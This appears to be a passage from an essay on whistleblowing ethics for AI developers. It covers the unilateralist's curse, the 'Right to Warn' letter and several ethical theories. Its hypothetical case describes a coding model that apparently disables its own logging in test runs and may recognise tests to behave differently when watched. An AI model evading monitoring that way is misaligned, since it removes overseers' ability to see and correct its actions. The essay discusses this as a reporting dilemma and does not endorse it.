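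Someone will wrongly think publication worthwhile if her error is above +1, which has a probability *p* of about 16%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* people publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*:

| People who could publish | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is selfish, and their estimates aren't biased on average. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. These people might share their evidence, hold a vote, defer to an existing institution or demand a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally likely, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.

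Their slogan for deferring is "comply in action, defy in thought." An engineer can therefore still believe the officer is wrong about the model, and keep telling him so, while leaving the decision to him.

### Why it might not be

The officer may know more than the engineer and still have a conflict of interest. At Danske Bank, many well-informed people handled Howard Wilkinson's warning, but his concern still stalled. The argument from division of responsibility also works only if the person responsible carries out that responsibility.

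Mistakes about irreversible harm are also much harder to correct. If an officer wrongly dismisses a complaint about an expenses claim, an auditor can recover the money next year. Once Challenger had launched, Boisjoly's managers could not go back and act on his warning.

Sometimes the engineer is the only person who knows about the concern. If she stops, nobody else can take it further. The unilateralist's curse is also weakest here, since nobody else might publish.

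Even in a large company, the curse can lead to too little disclosure rather than too much. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when any one person can block an initiative, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Suppose a concern has to pass a manager, the designated officer and the chief executive before the company tells a regulator, and each of them has a 16% chance of wrongly stopping a sound report. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them stops it is about 40%.

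Bostrom and colleagues also accept that their principle could make matters worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. Fear of losing one's job is an obvious reason for such reluctance. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes another of their concessions, that it isn't at all clear that following the principle would have served people better historically. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed the leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

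They reply that we may remember the successful mavericks better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders who would have wanted to know. The second point also helps the engineer, because if the people a model might hurt get a vote, she can't assume that her colleagues speak for everybody. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't apply to everyone who can act alone, and that it matters whether they allow for it. An engineer who knows she may be the most alarmed person in the building can therefore require better evidence before she acts, without ruling out action.

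Two fair arguments for internal reporting count mostly against publication: that an engineer who thinks she alone has seen a danger may be the only person who has misread the data, and that if the officer has a conflict of interest, she should go to a director rather than the newspapers. If she reports confidentially to a regulator, she doesn't spread the dangerous details to the world, and an institution makes the decision instead of the most alarmed employee. This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. The choice is harder when the regulator lacks the expertise or the power to act in time, because she must then either publish or let the matter drop.

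### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the developers to account. But they said confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues." Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 signed anonymously.

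They asked developers to commit to four principles:

- A company won't use agreements that forbid people to criticise it over risks, or punish critics by interfering with equity they have already earned.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
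- It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the last principle, the signatories want staff to keep their freedom to go public until there is an adequate process of the kind described in the second principle. Once there is one, they accept that staff should use it first.

This test differs from De George's, which requires an employee to exhaust the channels inside the company, up to the board. The signatories count a process as adequate only if it also reaches regulators and independent experts, so a company with an excellent internal hotline and nothing else can't insist that staff use it first. But they claim only a freedom to speak, so an employee who reports internally and then stops does nothing wrong by the letter's standards.

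In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, explains how he would apply the principles. In one example, an employee called Eve reports a concern anonymously to a company whose policy is to respond within 30 days. She hears nothing, so she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. Saunders approves of this, but he disapproves of a second example, in which Eve ignores the process and posts a rant on Twitter that gives away intellectual property.

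He would also send each concern to the board and to outsiders at the same time, so that no single recipient could suppress it. The independent organisation could then announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns about some issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. If people trusted the organisation, this would deal with much of the worry about dangerous information.

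The signatories don't define when a process has failed. Saunders writes that nobody should need the public route if the other processes are fair and responsive, which suggests that a reasoned rejection isn't a failure. But he also wants companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly claim that the process failed, and an employee who feels strongly might make that claim about any answer she disagrees with.

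#### What OpenAI replied

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that an OpenAI spokeswoman responded that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She doesn't address confidentiality in the quoted statement, but OpenAI's 2026 reporting policy still protects trade secrets.

The signatories agree that ordinary public criticism should protect trade secrets. The two sides differ over what a company may keep confidential when everything else has failed. Saunders notes that "confidential information" can cover anything nonpublic, including internal discussions that would be of no use to a competitor. An email in which a manager admits to ignoring a failed safety test wouldn't help anyone build a rival model, so a company's commercial interests seem a weak reason to keep it secret.

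Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific allegation in the New York Times, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Confidentiality agreements may explain why he said so little, but readers couldn't tell whether the signatories were withholding serious evidence or had little to share.

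### One concern and two replies

Suppose an engineer builds the monitoring for a coding model that will soon work on her company's servers with little supervision. In three of 400 test runs, the model appears to have switched off its own logging. She reports this to the designated officer six weeks before the launch.

In one version of the case, he replies after eight days and sends her a second team's results. The team found that a faulty timer had turned the logging off, replaced the timer, and saw no further failures in 2,000 runs. She still suspects that the model recognised the new tests and left the logging on, but he tells her why he thinks the timer is a better explanation.

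In the other version she hears nothing for 30 days, and the launch is now 12 days away.

| | He gives reasons | He is silent |
|---|---|---|
| De George | She may stop. Her evidence wouldn't convince an impartial observer | She must try the board before she may go public, but probably has no duty to go public |
| Davis | She must speak out if she is still justified in thinking the launch seriously wrong, and is right | The same, and nobody has given her a reason to change her mind |
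| Ceva and Bocchiola | The officer has answered for his decision, so she has probably done her part | The officer has failed in his own duty, and she should raise that too |
| Thompson | Her share of the responsibility is small if she relied on good reasons | What she does in the next 12 days is part of what she must answer for |
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | She is free to go public only if the company lacks an adequate process | She is free to go public |

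The officer's reply matters in most of these theories because it gives her new evidence. Two sets of informed people have now looked at the same problem and she is the one who disagrees, which is when she should worry most about the unilateralist's curse. Davis is more open to the possibility that she is right. If she is the company's expert on models that recognise tests, she may have good grounds to reject the officer's explanation. His courtesy also doesn't make her any less involved in the launch.

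The letter implies that if the company's process doesn't reach regulators and independent experts, an employee remains free to go public even after an excellent reply. De George would require her to go to the board first.

If the officer doesn't reply, the employee has no judgement to defer to. He may have settled the matter and forgotten to tell her, or he may never have opened her message. She can find out by sending another email, which takes little effort. Even someone who thinks that going public is more than duty requires can consistently hold that she ought to follow up.

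If he still doesn't answer, the theories give different advice. Under Ceva and Bocchiola's theory, she should press others in the company to answer for his silence. Under Davis's, she has to ask whether the launch depends on the monitoring she built, because if it does and the launch is seriously wrong, she is helping to cause it. Under De George's, she may stop after the board has heard her, since three odd runs out of 400 are unlikely to convince an impartial observer.

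If the model had switched off its logging in 300 runs, she would probably meet De George's condition about evidence. Her duty to speak out would then depend on whether going public would prevent the harm, which is more likely where a government agency can delay a launch. Under De George's theory, she is therefore less likely to have that duty in a country with no such agency, although people there may need her warning more.
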